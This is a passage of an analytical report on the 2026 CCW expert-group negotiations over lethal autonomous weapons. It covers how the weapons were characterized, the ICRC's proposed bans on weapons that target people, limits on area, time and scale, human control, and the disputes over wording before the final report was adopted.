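The last limit is in the opening words, which confine the description to the scope of the CCW and to "the purpose of these elements of an instrument". In December these words were still in square brackets, which usually mean that states have not agreed. The version that delegates read aloud on 31 August kept only the reference to the CCW. The CCW deals with armed conflict, so the description would not cover the same machine when a police force used it at home.

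### Paragraph 25 from June to September

The chair, Robert in den Bosch, circulated a new rolling text on 5 June 2026. On 7 July it became the substantive part of the GGE's draft report, with the characterization as paragraph 25. Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) quotes the June wording, in which "functionally integrated" now describes the components rather than the whole combination. The ICRC called the paragraph "workable and principled" in August and warned states not to narrow it. Norway told the GGE that the June version was "a marked step back" from the previous one.

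Norway complained about subparagraph A, which now had two sentences in tension with each other. The first covers a weapon even if a human being determines "a set of potential targets or characteristics thereof", while the second excludes it if the personnel planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or "group of targets".

Pakistan explained that armed forces usually define a group of targets by its characteristics. If "all tanks in this valley" counts as a group that the personnel have determined, the second sentence excludes weapons that the first one covers. A munition sent to search a wide area for hours, choosing its own targets from a broad category, would then fall outside the rules. Pakistan called such a weapon the "paradigm case" of what the GGE was meant to address.

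On 11 August the chair, In den Bosch, had suggested the phrase "specific group of targets". The ICRC wanted to change this to "group of specific targets", so that personnel would have to choose each target, such as each tank. Switzerland, Austria, Bangladesh and others agreed. In den Bosch had deliberately avoided that order because a group of individually chosen targets is just several targets, so the word "group" would add nothing. That is true, but the ICRC's version was safer for the same reason, since it would not let personnel choose a group without choosing each target in it.

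Brazil saw a different gap in the second sentence, which states had written to leave out fire-and-forget weapons, such as a missile that guides itself to a target after launch. These weapons usually arrive soon after launch, while the operator's knowledge is still current. But a loitering munition sent after one chosen target might search for hours or days, during which the surroundings could change completely. Brazil proposed excluding a weapon only if the personnel also determined "the time and circumstances of the engagement". Ireland supported this, according to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon session, reasoning that the operator's assessment becomes less reliable the longer and farther the weapon travels.

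India, Israel and China also wanted the paragraph to define the systems it covered by what they were "designed to" do. China's version was the narrowest, since it would have covered only weapons designed to kill people. Norway answered that most weapons are designed to produce a physical effect that can serve several purposes, and that intent is hard to prove. India pointed out that the phrase "primarily designed to" in the CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons has led to disputes, but thought "designed to" alone would be safer. The chair was unenthusiastic about borrowing from that protocol.

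By the end of 31 August, the talks had produced a chair's paper on paragraph 25 alone, which UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists among the meeting's documents. When in den Bosch presented a revised draft report on 3 September, he asked delegations not to discuss that paragraph. According to the UN transcript, he was "still doing some thinking" and did not want to hold the same debate twice.

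The chair had good reason to leave paragraph 25 until late. Governments can accept a strict rule more easily if the definition leaves out their own weapons, so changing the paragraph could have reopened compromises elsewhere in the report. He also described the paragraph as two packages, one made up of the main sentence and subparagraph B and the other of the two halves of subparagraph A, and warned that removing any piece would tear the text apart.

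On 4 September, shortly before the GGE adopted its final report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3), he read out how the group understood the paragraph. In the United Nations transcript of that session, the decisive words are "is capable of". They apply to everything that follows, "including the manner of engagement", regardless of what a system was designed for or what its primary function is. So a drone built to hit vehicles would still count as a LAWS if it could do the three tasks by itself. The mention of a "manner of engagement" suggests that the main sentence had gained some wording on lethal force. If so, that wording refers to capability, and subparagraph B still covers attacks in which nobody dies. New Zealand had said on 31 August that any such addition would need this explanation.

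The chair also addressed Pakistan's concern. The final text keeps "specific group of targets", but he said this meant a group that the personnel themselves had determined, such as "a particular formation that the personnel identified". If the personnel choose only a category and the system decides which objects within it to strike, the rules would still cover the weapon. The ICRC therefore got most of the meaning it wanted, although the text does not use its wording.

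The chair's spoken explanation is weaker protection than clear wording in the text would be. When he invited comments, only Türkiye spoke. It did not dispute his reading, but it stressed that the paragraph was only descriptive and left future understandings open. A week later Colombia asked that future work build on the chair's explanation as well as on the report, which would be unnecessary if the text were clear. The subtitle of EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), "Consensus Without Agreement?", fits this outcome.

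The United States and Italy were more positive at the preparatory meeting for the Review Conference that week. The United States said a characterization had "long eluded" the group because the technology kept changing and the text could easily cover too much or too little. According to the United Nations transcript, it thought the result described clearly and flexibly what sets these weapons apart. It could accept this description without accepting a treaty. Italy praised the paragraph for being broad enough to refine when states negotiate an instrument. This was consistent with its request on 31 August to leave any exclusion of particular weapons until those negotiations.

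### Five test cases

The table applies the ICRC's definition and the GGE's final characterization, read with the chair's explanation, to five kinds of technology.

| Technology | ICRC definition | GGE characterization | Point in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval mine | Covered | Disputed | Whether a mine "identifies" a target, and whether long-established weapons belong in the talks |
| Ship's automatic missile defence | Covered | Covered on the wording | Whether states should exclude it later |
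| Loitering munition that hunts radars | Covered | Covered if it searches for a type of radar | Long searches for one radar that the crew chose |
| Drone that completes an attack on its pilot's chosen target | Not covered | Not covered | What happens if the drone switches targets |
| Software that only recommends targets | Not covered | Not covered | How much outside equipment belongs to a weapon |

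Mines, which the ICRC counts as autonomous, are harder to fit into the GGE's three functions. A simple contact mine explodes when a hull touches it, which hardly counts as identifying anything. A more advanced mine that compares a ship's noise and magnetic field with a stored signature fits much better. China would probably leave out both kinds, since it told the GGE that the talks should not include long-existing weapons that international law already regulates. But Chile stressed that the characterization is not restricted to systems with AI, so a mine's simplicity alone would not exclude it.

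A ship's missile defence system fits the description well. Once the crew turns it on, it detects, chooses and fires at incoming missiles. On the chair's reading, the crew's approval of a category of target does not exclude the system from the description. Norway said some governments wanted to avoid covering these systems as far as possible, but it saw no harm in covering them because they raised no particular concern about human control.

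Whether a radar-hunting munition meets the characterization depends on how its crew uses it. If the crew sends it to find any radar of a certain type, it counts as a LAWS. If the crew has chosen one radar at a known site, the exclusion applies. Brazil's objection is strongest here, because an enemy can switch a radar off or move it next to a hospital while the munition circles. The chair's explanation did not mention how long a weapon may search.

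This creates a practical problem for rules on development and testing, because the main sentence describes what a machine can do, while the exclusion depends on what people decide in a particular attack. An engineer testing a munition that can work either way has no attack to judge it by. The sensible reading is that the rules cover such a munition because of its capability until someone uses it against a specific target, though the chair's explanation did not address this directly.

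A drone that finishes an attack after its pilot has chosen a truck falls outside both definitions. France said the text does not apply if a human, rather than the system, does the targeting. But if the drone loses the truck behind some trees and picks another that looks similar, the machine has selected a target. Whether a drone can do that depends on its software, and an inspector could not tell by looking at the outside of the drone.

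The rules would not cover software that only recommends targets, because a person decides whether to attack. If an army connected the same software to armed drones and removed that decision, the combination would meet both definitions. The software would still be excluded if an officer approved each recommendation after glancing at it for a few seconds. This is a serious limit for anyone worried mainly about systems such as Lavender, the Israeli target-recommendation software. But broadening the definition to include such systems would also bring in much ordinary intelligence software, which is poorly suited to rules written for weapons that act alone.

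### Errors of scope

A definition that is too wide loses the support of the governments whose weapons matter most. Ukraine reminded the GGE that an instrument's effectiveness would depend on states' readiness to accept it. India thought its concern about civilian research was more pressing for this paragraph, because it mentions technological components that are not weapons in themselves. Norway and Pakistan answered that the characterization prohibits nothing by itself, and that the rules later in the text can treat harmless systems lightly. That is true, but once the definition covers a navy's missile defence, the navy has to trust that later negotiators will write light rules for it, and governments tend to be wary of such promises.

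If the definition is too narrow, none of the safeguards will apply to some dangerous weapons. South Africa proposed that the definition require a system to be able to "positively identify" its target, which it hoped would bring more certainty and clearer accountability. Norway pointed out that a weapon too crude to identify anything reliably would then not count as a LAWS, so the worst weapons would be exempt. Reliable identification makes sense as a requirement for weapons the rules already cover, but not as the test of whether they are covered.

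A definition tied to current technology would also fail, though more slowly. If the text covered only weapons that use machine learning, it would not cover a drone that followed a fixed rule to attack anything warm and moving, and lawyers would argue about which software counts as learning. The GGE avoided this by describing the weapons' functions. Subparagraph C also allows the characterization to be modified later. In December it mentioned only the possible exclusion of certain systems, but by 31 August it also mentioned inclusion.

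Norway still preferred to begin with a broad text, because negotiators can narrow a definition more easily than they can widen it. The consensus rule only partly supports this argument, because it would let any government block new exclusions as well as a wider definition.

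## Writing the prohibitions and limits

Under the two-tier approach that the ICRC set out in May 2021, states would ban an autonomous weapon outright if no limit on its use could make the risk acceptable. They would allow other autonomous weapons only under limits tight enough for the user to judge every likely strike in advance. *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, by Article 36, a British group that works on weapons law, described the approach as reflecting an emerging consensus on how to respond to these weapons. On 31 August 2026, Brazil endorsed a "two-tiered approach" in the GGE on behalf of 39 parties, according to the United Nations transcript.

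Governments can agree on two tiers without agreeing on what to ban. The December 2025 text of the GGE on LAWS prohibits using weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or cannot be used in compliance with IHL. It also prohibits attacking civilians with a LAWS. Existing law forbids all of this. The ICRC would add a ban on weapons that target people, even though such weapons might conceivably be used lawfully.

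In its working paper of August 2026, the ICRC said it wanted states to keep the characterization in the GGE's July draft, the prohibitions (paragraphs 31 to 34), the requirement of human judgement and control (paragraph 36), and the duties on testing and reliability (paragraphs 38 and 39). It also proposed adding paragraph 35 bis, which would ban LAWS that target people, and 36(b) bis, which would confine all others to targets that are military objectives by nature ("bis" marks a provision added between existing ones). Human Rights Watch (2026) was willing to settle for the draft "in either its current form or a stronger one", and named paragraph 36 among the parts to keep.

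### Weapons whose effects nobody can predict

The ICRC's *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General*, from March 2024, contains draft treaty language that would prohibit any autonomous weapon that fails either of two tests. The user must be able to understand, predict and explain how the weapon will function in normal or expected use, and in particular what will trigger it. The user must also be able to predict the weapon's effects and limit them as international humanitarian law requires.

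The user of a munition that recognises tanks by their heat needs to know which heat patterns count as a match, whether a hot afternoon changes the readings, and how the weapon reacts if the enemy lights fires as decoys. The ICRC compares this with a laser-guided bomb, whose user has to know that a smokescreen can interfere with the laser. Some weapons would fail the test in every expected setting, so states could not develop them at all. Others might be predictable in open desert but not in a town, and the ban would then apply only in the town.

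Paragraph 32 of the July draft partly covers this by prohibiting the use of a LAWS if the user cannot anticipate its effects in an attack and limit them as IHL requires. But it does not require anyone to explain how the weapon works. Suppose trials show that a weapon's recognition program identifies tanks reliably, but its engineers cannot say which features it uses. The weapon might satisfy paragraph 32 and still fail the ICRC's test. The ICRC therefore also wanted to keep paragraph 39(c), which sets requirements of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability.

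One delegation told the GGE that the legal standard is "prospective and not of perfect prediction", according to a United Nations transcript of the group's last session. That is right, but the ICRC asks only for "a reasonable degree of certainty". The two therefore disagree about how much certainty is enough, and neither offered a figure.

The demand for an explanation is harder to defend. Doctors prescribe some medicines that nobody fully understands, because trials show that they work. The best answer is that weapons, unlike medicines, face an enemy who tries to make them fail. Tests cover only the conditions that the testers thought of, and a commander who knows what a program reacts to is more likely to foresee how it will fail when the enemy changes those conditions. Stop Killer Robots went further in March 2026, arguing that nobody could reliably test the more complex systems as envisaged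 in the GGE's text.

The ICRC is less clear about how much AI its ban would cover. Most of its legal argument concerns weapons that continue learning after activation, but its closing recommendations give weapons "which incorporate machine learning" as likely examples of unpredictable ones. That description also fits weapons whose recognition software was fully trained before they left the factory, as much modern image recognition software is before use. The GGE's December text was narrower, telling states to ensure that a LAWS cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. Armed forces would find that rule easier to accept, but it does not address software that stays fixed after training and works in ways nobody understands.

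Swarms raise a similar difficulty. When many drones react to one another, the group can behave in ways that nobody programmed, and the ICRC says users could predict this behaviour only as a set of probabilities. Gunners also work with probabilities, but their shells scatter around a point they chose. A forecast for a swarm depends on what its sensors will detect, which the commander may not know.

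### Weapons that target people

Paragraph 35 bis would prohibit developing and using LAWS "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The wording follows the law on anti-personnel mines. The paragraph would also cover any weapon whose target profile represents people in some other way, such as a drone that searches for body heat or the outline of a soldier with a rifle.

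The legal case rests on how quickly a fighter can gain protection from attack. If a drone swarm attacks eight soldiers in a field, the first strikes might leave one unconscious, one waving an arm in pain and one crawling towards the enemy line to surrender and get medical care. Two others might surrender. International humanitarian law would then protect all five, but the next drone might well strike them.

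Better sensors would help only up to a point, because some of the relevant facts are not visible. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. IHL still protects him from attack if he wants to sell them for personal gain, but if he is taking them to help the enemy, he loses that protection for as long as he takes part in hostilities. A sentry might also misjudge his motive, but can look for further signs and hold fire if in doubt.

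The ICRC's warning about "no quarter" concerns scale. The ICRC argues that a commander who launches a large swarm may break the rule even without intending to leave no survivors, because a swarm that cannot recognise surrender or wounds will foreseeably go on striking soldiers who are already out of the fight. An artillery shell cannot accept a surrender either, but a gun crew can stop firing when an observer reports white flags, whereas a swarm without a link to its user continues until it runs out of targets, munitions or time. The argument is weaker against a swarm that someone is watching and can call off.

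The ICRC also has ethical reasons for this ban. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) quotes an ICRC expert as saying that such weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". In its 2024 submission, the ICRC says that killing people through a machine process undermines the agency of the person using force and the dignity of the person killed. Stop Killer Robots also warns that a program that learns from biased data what a fighter looks like may pick out people from groups that already suffer discrimination. In the December text, states are asked to reduce unintended bias "as much as possible", but the campaign says that nobody can eliminate it and that a ban would prevent this kind of killing altogether.

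The ethical argument also shows an awkward limit in 35 bis. The paragraph depends on what triggers the weapon, so a munition that destroys a tank and its crew would remain legal. Notes to the ICRC's position (ICRC 2021) quote a study by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which found that inhabited targets such as aircraft, vehicles and buildings could also raise ethical concerns. The Holy See wanted the ban to cover LAWS whose use can be expected to cause incidental loss of civilian life as well. That would rule out many attacks on tanks near houses, and far fewer armed forces would accept it. The ICRC's line is easier to apply, but its defenders have to rely mainly on the legal grounds, since a machine process also kills the tank's crew.

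Possible police use is another reason for the ban. A soldier may attack an enemy combatant who poses no immediate threat, but a police officer has to judge what the person is doing and whether anything milder than force would work. A weapon that reacts to the presence of a human body cannot make that judgement. The CCW deals with armed conflict, so 35 bis would protect people from police weapons only indirectly, by keeping armies from developing weapons that police might later adopt.

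The ICRC's concern about armed groups and criminals also supports the ban, but its August wording is weaker on this point than its 2024 draft. That draft would also have banned producing, stockpiling and transferring weapons that target people, while 35 bis mentions only developing and using them. A government that bought such weapons ready-made and stored them could argue that it had neither developed nor used them.

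An army that expects mass infantry assaults has a serious objection to the ban. Suppose hundreds of soldiers are crossing open ground that civilians left months ago, and jamming has cut the defenders' links to their drones. A weapon that attacked anyone in that strip for ten minutes might endanger no civilians and save the defenders' lives. In the GGE on 31 August, Ukraine asked delegates to consider "realistic scenarios" and to balance humanity with military necessity, though it did not put the case this way. The African Group supported prohibitions and restrictions but did not want them to limit states' lawful acquisition of technology they need for their defence.

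The ICRC replies that it is hard to envisage a realistic combat situation in which such a weapon would not create a significant risk of violations. The assault is a good test of that claim, because a failed assault leaves many wounded and surrendering soldiers on the field. The ICRC also points out that states ban some weapons that could be used lawfully, because they weigh a weapon's military usefulness against its risks. In 1996 states tightened the rules on landmines, requiring fencing, monitoring and other safeguards. A year later, most of them decided that these rules were not enough for anti-personnel mines and banned them.

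Defenders would still have machine guns, artillery and piloted drones, but the ban would weaken them militarily. The European governments that recently left the landmine treaty evidently found a similar loss unacceptable. Negotiators could meet the objection by allowing the weapons in areas that civilians have left. But armies would then have a lawful reason to develop and stockpile them, and the safeguard would work only if commanders kept to the permitted areas.

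### Limits on what a weapon may attack

The ICRC's other insertion would restrict LAWS to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, which remain military whatever their current use. Its working paper gives the example of a civilian bus that is a military objective only while an army borrows it to carry soldiers. If the soldiers get off at noon and the bus goes back to carrying civilians, a munition launched at eleven with that type of bus in its target profile would still strike it at one o'clock.

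Tanks and warships are also easier to tell apart from civilian objects. The ICRC says a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon designed to react to a type of military submarine, but trucks full of fleeing civilians could easily trigger one aimed at similar utility trucks used by soldiers.

These two advantages do not always go together. A supply truck built for an army is arguably military by nature, yet it may look much like a commercial model. The ICRC's list of such objectives includes weapons, radars and "typical military vehicles such as tanks", but it is unclear whether the supply truck qualifies. If it does, 36(b) bis would permit a weapon likely to confuse military trucks with civilian ones. Negotiators could solve this by listing the permitted targets or by also requiring that a weapon's sensors can reliably distinguish permitted targets from civilian objects.

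The ICRC said that earlier versions of the rolling text had contained the restriction, but the December version it cites uses the phrase "military objects". That may have been intended to mean the same thing, but a government could read it to include the bus while soldiers are aboard. The December text also listed the restriction among measures that states "should" take. The ICRC wanted to put 36(b) bis in the corresponding list in the July draft, so even if states had accepted it, it might have had less force than a prohibition such as 35 bis.

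Armed forces can object that many important targets are military only because of their use or location, and that some serve both civilians and soldiers. The ICRC's examples include a hotel housing troops and a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross. Under 36(b) bis, autonomous weapons could not attack either. A person could still choose the bridge as a target and fire a guided missile at it, because the restriction applies only when a weapon selects its own targets. The 2024 submission suggests exempting a weapon that can work autonomously when its user does not use it that way.

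The rule has little effect on attacks against a bridge, which stays where it is. But a commander would have to give up some lawful attacks on supply trucks moving behind enemy lines, where jamming may prevent a pilot from selecting each truck individually. The ICRC accepts this because the risk of hitting a civilian object by mistake is highest for targets of this kind.

### Limits on area, time and scale

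The ICRC would also limit how long an autonomous weapon operates, how large an area it covers and how many strikes it makes. Its legal paper cites precedents for such limits in older treaties. In 1907 states agreed that certain naval mines must become harmless once their users lose control of them. The 1996 mine protocol limits how long some mines can remain active. The cluster munitions treaty exempts weapons with fewer than ten explosive submunitions if each is designed to detect and engage a single object and can destroy or deactivate itself.

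Neither the ICRC nor the December text proposes numerical limits like those in the cluster munitions treaty. The December text says that limits on targets, duration, area and engagements should help the people responsible to adequately anticipate and control a weapon's effects. This flexible test can suit both a ship's missile defence and a munition over a road. But two commanders could apply it to the same munition and set time limits of ten minutes and ten hours, and a treaty is supposed to reduce such disagreements.

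The ICRC's papers propose different limits on the situations in which autonomous weapons may be used. The 2024 submission says that users should "avoid concentrations of civilians or civilian objects", while the legal paper of December 2025 would allow autonomous weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. The later limit is much stricter, since one inhabited farmhouse in the area would rule out using such a weapon.

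An invented example shows why these limits matter. A munition attacks everything it classes as a tank. It detects 95% of tanks but mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for tanks. In a wide area, over a long period, it encounters 20 tanks and 2,000 civilian vehicles, so it makes 19 correct strikes (95% of 20) and 20 wrong ones (1% of 2,000). More than half of its strikes hit civilian vehicles, although it classifies 99% of civilian vehicles correctly.

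If the commander limits the area and time so that the munition meets the same 20 tanks but only 100 civilian vehicles, it makes one wrong strike. If smoke, mud and decoys then raise the error rate to 5%, it makes five.

| Invented case | Civilian vehicles met | Misclassified | Tanks struck | Civilian vehicles struck |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Wide area, long period | 2,000 | 1% | 19 | 20 |
| Limited area and time | 100 | 1% | 19 | 1 |
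| Limited area and time, battlefield conditions | 100 | 5% | 19 | 5 |

The number of wrong strikes is the error rate multiplied by the number of civilian vehicles the weapon encounters. A manufacturer's accuracy figure is therefore of little use without information on where the weapon will operate and for how long. The commander has some control over the number of vehicles encountered but may learn the battlefield error rate only afterwards.

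Tanks are military objectives by nature, so 36(b) bis would not by itself prevent any of these wrong strikes. A cap on the number of strikes would reduce the total harm but not the proportion of mistakes. If the munition could strike only ten times in the wide area, about five strikes would still be wrong. Keeping it away from civilian vehicles would prevent all of these errors, whatever the error rate. That is the best argument for the ICRC's stricter limit. On the ICRC's reading of IHL, a commander who can reasonably expect even the one wrong strike should not activate the weapon.

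These figures are averages. At the 1% error rate, the munition would have about a 37% chance of hitting none of the 100 vehicles if each error were independent. But errors may cluster, because a program that mistakes one model of farm vehicle for a tank may strike every vehicle of that model. The calculation also assumes the munition assesses each vehicle only once, but a munition that circles for hours has repeated chances to make a mistake.

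The example counts vehicles, not people, so a bus with forty passengers counts the same as an empty van. It leaves out bystanders near the 19 tanks, crews trying to surrender and any supervisor who might cancel a strike. It also assumes that the commander can narrow the area without missing any tanks. It does not compare the autonomous weapon with a piloted drone or an artillery barrage on the same ground, so it cannot show whether the autonomous weapon was the more harmful choice.

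### Human supervision

A supervisor could prevent some of the wrong strikes in the example. The ICRC wants a person to be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, intervene in time and switch it off, "to the maximum extent feasible". If this is not feasible, the weapon must be able to destroy or neutralise itself, and the 2024 draft adds a backup that deactivates it, such as a battery that runs out.

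Some governments feared that the GGE's text would demand more than this. The delegation that had objected to perfect prediction also opposed a phrase about retaining the capacity to give effect to human judgement "throughout the operation of the system". It said the phrase seemed to require constant human control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy and be impossible in practice. Türkiye wanted the group to restore a sentence saying that human control does not imply constant direct control. It also warned that some weapons must keep limited autonomy to complete their mission or defend themselves when an enemy disrupts their communications.

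The ICRC's proposal already allows for much of this. In its 2024 submission, the ICRC says that IHL requires control over a weapon's effects in a particular attack, but not necessarily direct control over the weapon at every stage. A user who cannot maintain a radio link may therefore rely on tight limits set before launch. These limits protect civilians less well than a supervisor would, however. A munition set to destroy itself after thirty minutes can still hit a bus in the tenth minute. The ICRC acknowledges in its legal paper that a self-destruct mechanism does not by itself fulfil the duty to take precautions.

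### Verification and overlap with existing law

Verification is a problem for all of these rules, because a software update could turn a permitted anti-tank drone into one that targets people. The ICRC answers that states should not delay clear prohibitions until they have agreed on verification. It points out that the CCW's protocols and the Biological Weapons Convention have no verification provisions.

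These precedents show that states can agree on a ban without verification, but not that they will all obey it. The Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme after joining the convention. Investigators could more easily detect the use of a banned autonomous weapon than its development, because they can sometimes recover the weapon's computer and read its code, as Ukrainian experts said they did in Zaporizhzhia. A treaty would depend largely on governments policing themselves to prevent development. The ICRC's draft would require them to prevent and punish violations by people under their jurisdiction, and it leaves room for negotiators to add reporting and verification.

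Governments also disagree about whether the rules should add anything to existing law. Türkiye complained on 31 August that parts of the text seemed to create "new and prescriptive obligations", and wanted the GGE to state expressly that the elements created no rights or obligations. The opposite complaint is that a text that only repeats IHL is unnecessary.

The complaint about repetition is fair for the ban on attacking civilians with a LAWS, because attacking civilians is already illegal with any weapon. It is less fair for paragraph 32, which applies the general rules on indiscriminate weapons and attacks to the problem of unpredictable effects. A shared text on that point could bring states' interpretations closer together, even if it created no new duty.

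The ICRC intended its two insertions, by contrast, to go further than existing law. It described such rules as "additional and complementary to existing IHL" and wanted to ensure that the text "does not merely restate" the law. A government willing only to restate its existing obligations could therefore support most of the prohibitions the ICRC wanted to keep, but neither of the two it wanted to add.

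## Agreeing a common text in the expert group

Any party could block the GGE's report, so its text had to be acceptable both to governments that wanted new obligations and to those that would only restate existing ones. According to the United Nations transcript of the September 2026 preparatory meeting, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, had 30 days of formal meetings to find such a text, ten a year from 2024 to 2026. He also held many informal consultations between those meetings.

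### The rolling text and the March session

In den Bosch proposed the rolling text during the group's second session of 2024. He had assembled it from governments' proposals and the group's earlier work, and he kept revising it as comments came in. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists full or partial revisions from March, May and September of that year. He later said the text had moved delegates from political positioning to legal, military and technical detail.

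The December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS text opened with the proviso that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". A delegation could therefore accept a sentence provisionally and reopen it later. This made governments more willing to try out wording, but it also let each of them veto the whole text until the last night of the group's talks.

The group met again from 2 to 6 March 2026. Delegates read through the whole text in three days (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). On Wednesday night the chair circulated revisions of three of the text's five parts, and delegates spent the rest of the week mostly on the description of the weapons and on human control. The United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Many delegations found this too weak. A commander can take great care in deciding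 to launch a weapon and still be unable to limit what it does afterwards.

On the last day, Pakistan's delegate recalled how the group had finished its 2023 report. According to the United Nations transcript, he said delegates were asked at one or two in the morning whether they could live with each passage, until they had deleted almost everything. Belgium feared another "consensus spree" of deletions and suggested writing the report so that not every delegation had to endorse every word. In den Bosch said he would consider it a failure if the group could report only that it had held a good discussion.

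Russia had asked for a draft report by early June so that its ministries could study it before the summer holidays. In den Bosch issued a new rolling text on 5 June and the draft report, which included the rolling text in its conclusions, on 7 July. Austria and Pakistan had preferred to put the text in an annex, as the group had done with its Guiding Principles in 2019. Because the text was in the conclusions, all the parties had to adopt it as their own findings, which was roughly what Belgium had hoped to avoid.

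On 11 August he circulated further suggestions, which he presented as an aid to discussion, not a new draft. He held three more consultations that month. When the final session opened on 31 August, he told delegates that they could use the room for only 30 more hours, according to the United Nations transcript.

### "Shall", "should" and "must"

In a treaty, "shall" normally creates a duty, while "should" only recommends. The GGE was not writing a treaty, and neither verb suited the large part of its text that described duties states already had.

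Because of this difficulty, the draft lost one of the prohibitions that the ICRC had asked the group to keep. It was in paragraph 34 of the July draft, which dealt with manufacturing, among other matters. The revised draft that in den Bosch presented on Thursday 3 September left the paragraph out. He explained that some delegations, which he did not name, could not accept "shall" because it implied treaty language, while "should" risked watering down existing obligations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium expressed regret, according to the United Nations transcript.

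His concern about "should" was reasonable. If governments write that they "should" refrain from something the law already forbids, a lawyer may later cite the sentence as evidence that the prohibition is only advice. Omitting the paragraph avoids that risk but leaves the group without an agreed position on manufacturing. In den Bosch said the matter could return in future negotiations, but this offered some reassurance only to governments that expected negotiations to take place.

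Elsewhere the group settled on "must". Türkiye said before the adoption that it read the word as reflecting only existing obligations that each state had already accepted. On that reading, the same "must" could require different things of different states. Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I, which contains the written duty to review new weapons, so it would conduct the legal reviews mentioned in the report according to its own obligations. The United Nations transcript shows that Türkiye applied the same reading to at least six paragraphs.

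For the measures that give effect to human control, in den Bosch tried using no such verb. His August wording was that control and human judgement "include" certain measures, "inter alia". Egypt objected that this did not specify who had to act and left states free to treat the list as aspirational. South Korea, Czechia and India welcomed the wording because they regarded the measures as examples. The United States would have preferred a longer list from which each state could choose. It doubted that the rules on people authorising changes to a weapon's parameters and on switching it off belonged in a list limited to measures that are always necessary. Ireland wanted the list to stay mandatory and warned that otherwise the text would do little more than restate IHL.

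### The package on control and human judgement

Delegates spent much of Tuesday 1 September debating the order of the words "human", "judgment" and "control". Many states had called for "meaningful human control" for years, and Sweden reminded the group that the phrase in later drafts, "context-appropriate human judgment and control", was already a compromise. In den Bosch proposed "control and human judgment", because some delegations thought putting "human" directly before "control" made the phrase ambiguous.

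The United States welcomed the change. According to the United Nations transcript, it argued that the group had never agreed on the term "human control", and that armed forces had built automated controls into weapons for decades. These controls could carry out a human decision without a person operating them. The United Kingdom also supported the new order, arguing that only humans exercise judgement and bear legal responsibility, while states put control measures in place to ensure that the law is respected.

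Egypt made the fullest case against putting "control" first. It said that judgement gives control its meaning, because someone has to decide what the law requires before a control can enforce that decision. With "control" first, a government might claim that a weapon complied because it had technical limits, even if nobody had thought properly about the attack. The African Group, South Africa, New Zealand, Brazil and Austria also preferred to put judgement first. Germany did too, but thought that the content of these paragraphs mattered more than the word order.

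Germany was right, because the next sentence affected commanders more directly. In den Bosch proposed that people could exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determined from the attack's anticipated effects that it would comply with IHL. Czechia gave examples of indirect control, such as setting a weapon's target profile, area, time limits and stopping conditions before deployment. It added that no one may hand the legal assessment to another autonomous system.

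Suppose a commander makes the required determination of compliance at eight in the morning and launches a munition that searches until noon. At ten, civilians start using the road. Under the proposed sentence, the commander might already have done everything required. New Zealand, Switzerland and Brazil objected that a prior finding of compliance was not enough, and Austria said it could not accept a one-off authorisation. The United States, by contrast, thought that existing law did not require a specific determination of compliance and that making one was not always practical.

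Ireland proposed replacement text under which people could exercise control directly or indirectly. Constant direct control was unnecessary, but people had to retain the judgement needed to determine that the weapon's effects would comply with IHL. They also had to remain able to "give effect to that judgment throughout the operation of the system". Brazil, Austria and Mexico supported the idea, and France found parts of it promising. South Korea said it needed more time to study the new concepts. Germany suggested dropping the words from "throughout" onwards, since they might imply constant oversight. That would have made agreement easier, but it would also have removed the words that covered civilians who arrive while the system is operating.

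The chair also proposed deleting a limit on how many engagements a weapon could undertake by itself. Egypt called it one of the few safeguards that anyone could count and verify, and Ireland, Portugal, Mexico and Stop Killer Robots wanted to keep it. Czechia replied that a defensive system facing many incoming threats may have to fire many times within moments. Italy thought that armies might respond to a cap by fielding more systems. The chair answered that the text already limited the scale of an operation. It does, but without a number that limit can be interpreted in very different ways.

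States also disagreed about which law the weapons had to comply with. In den Bosch's August wording referred to applicable international law, "in particular" IHL. Türkiye and Russia wanted IHL alone. Portugal answered that human rights law and international criminal law also apply in war. The United States then suggested a phrase from the CCW's own preamble, "rules of international law applicable in armed conflict", which Switzerland, South Korea, India and Peru were willing to consider. Two days later, In den Bosch based his revised paragraph on that preamble, pointing out that every party had already agreed to its language.

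All these paragraphs formed a package in Thursday's draft, and the chair moved its discussion to an informal meeting that evening. The new word order remained, since Türkiye was still referring to "control and human judgment" throughout the text on Friday. Egypt had warned on Tuesday that admitting more work was needed would be better than adopting language "emptied of the substance", but it did not block the report.

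### Predictability and explainability

Another dispute was over paragraph 39(c), which requires predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. Traceability means, roughly, that investigators can later reconstruct what a weapon did and why. On Wednesday 2 September, Mexico welcomed the references to predictability, explainability and traceability, as the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026) records. Delegates also disagreed over whether to soften such words with "adequately" or "sufficiently".

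In den Bosch acknowledged on Thursday that some delegations did not regard the concepts as agreed terms in IHL and saw no shared interpretation of them. But many others attached great importance to the paragraph, so he kept it and added explanations of what the concepts required. He also changed a duty to ensure that people understand the weapon into a duty to ensure that it "can be understood", because nobody can guarantee another person's understanding.

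Despite the explanations, the final text contains no reference to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The terms were apparently removed in the last day and a half of the talks. This fits Austria's later complaint that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

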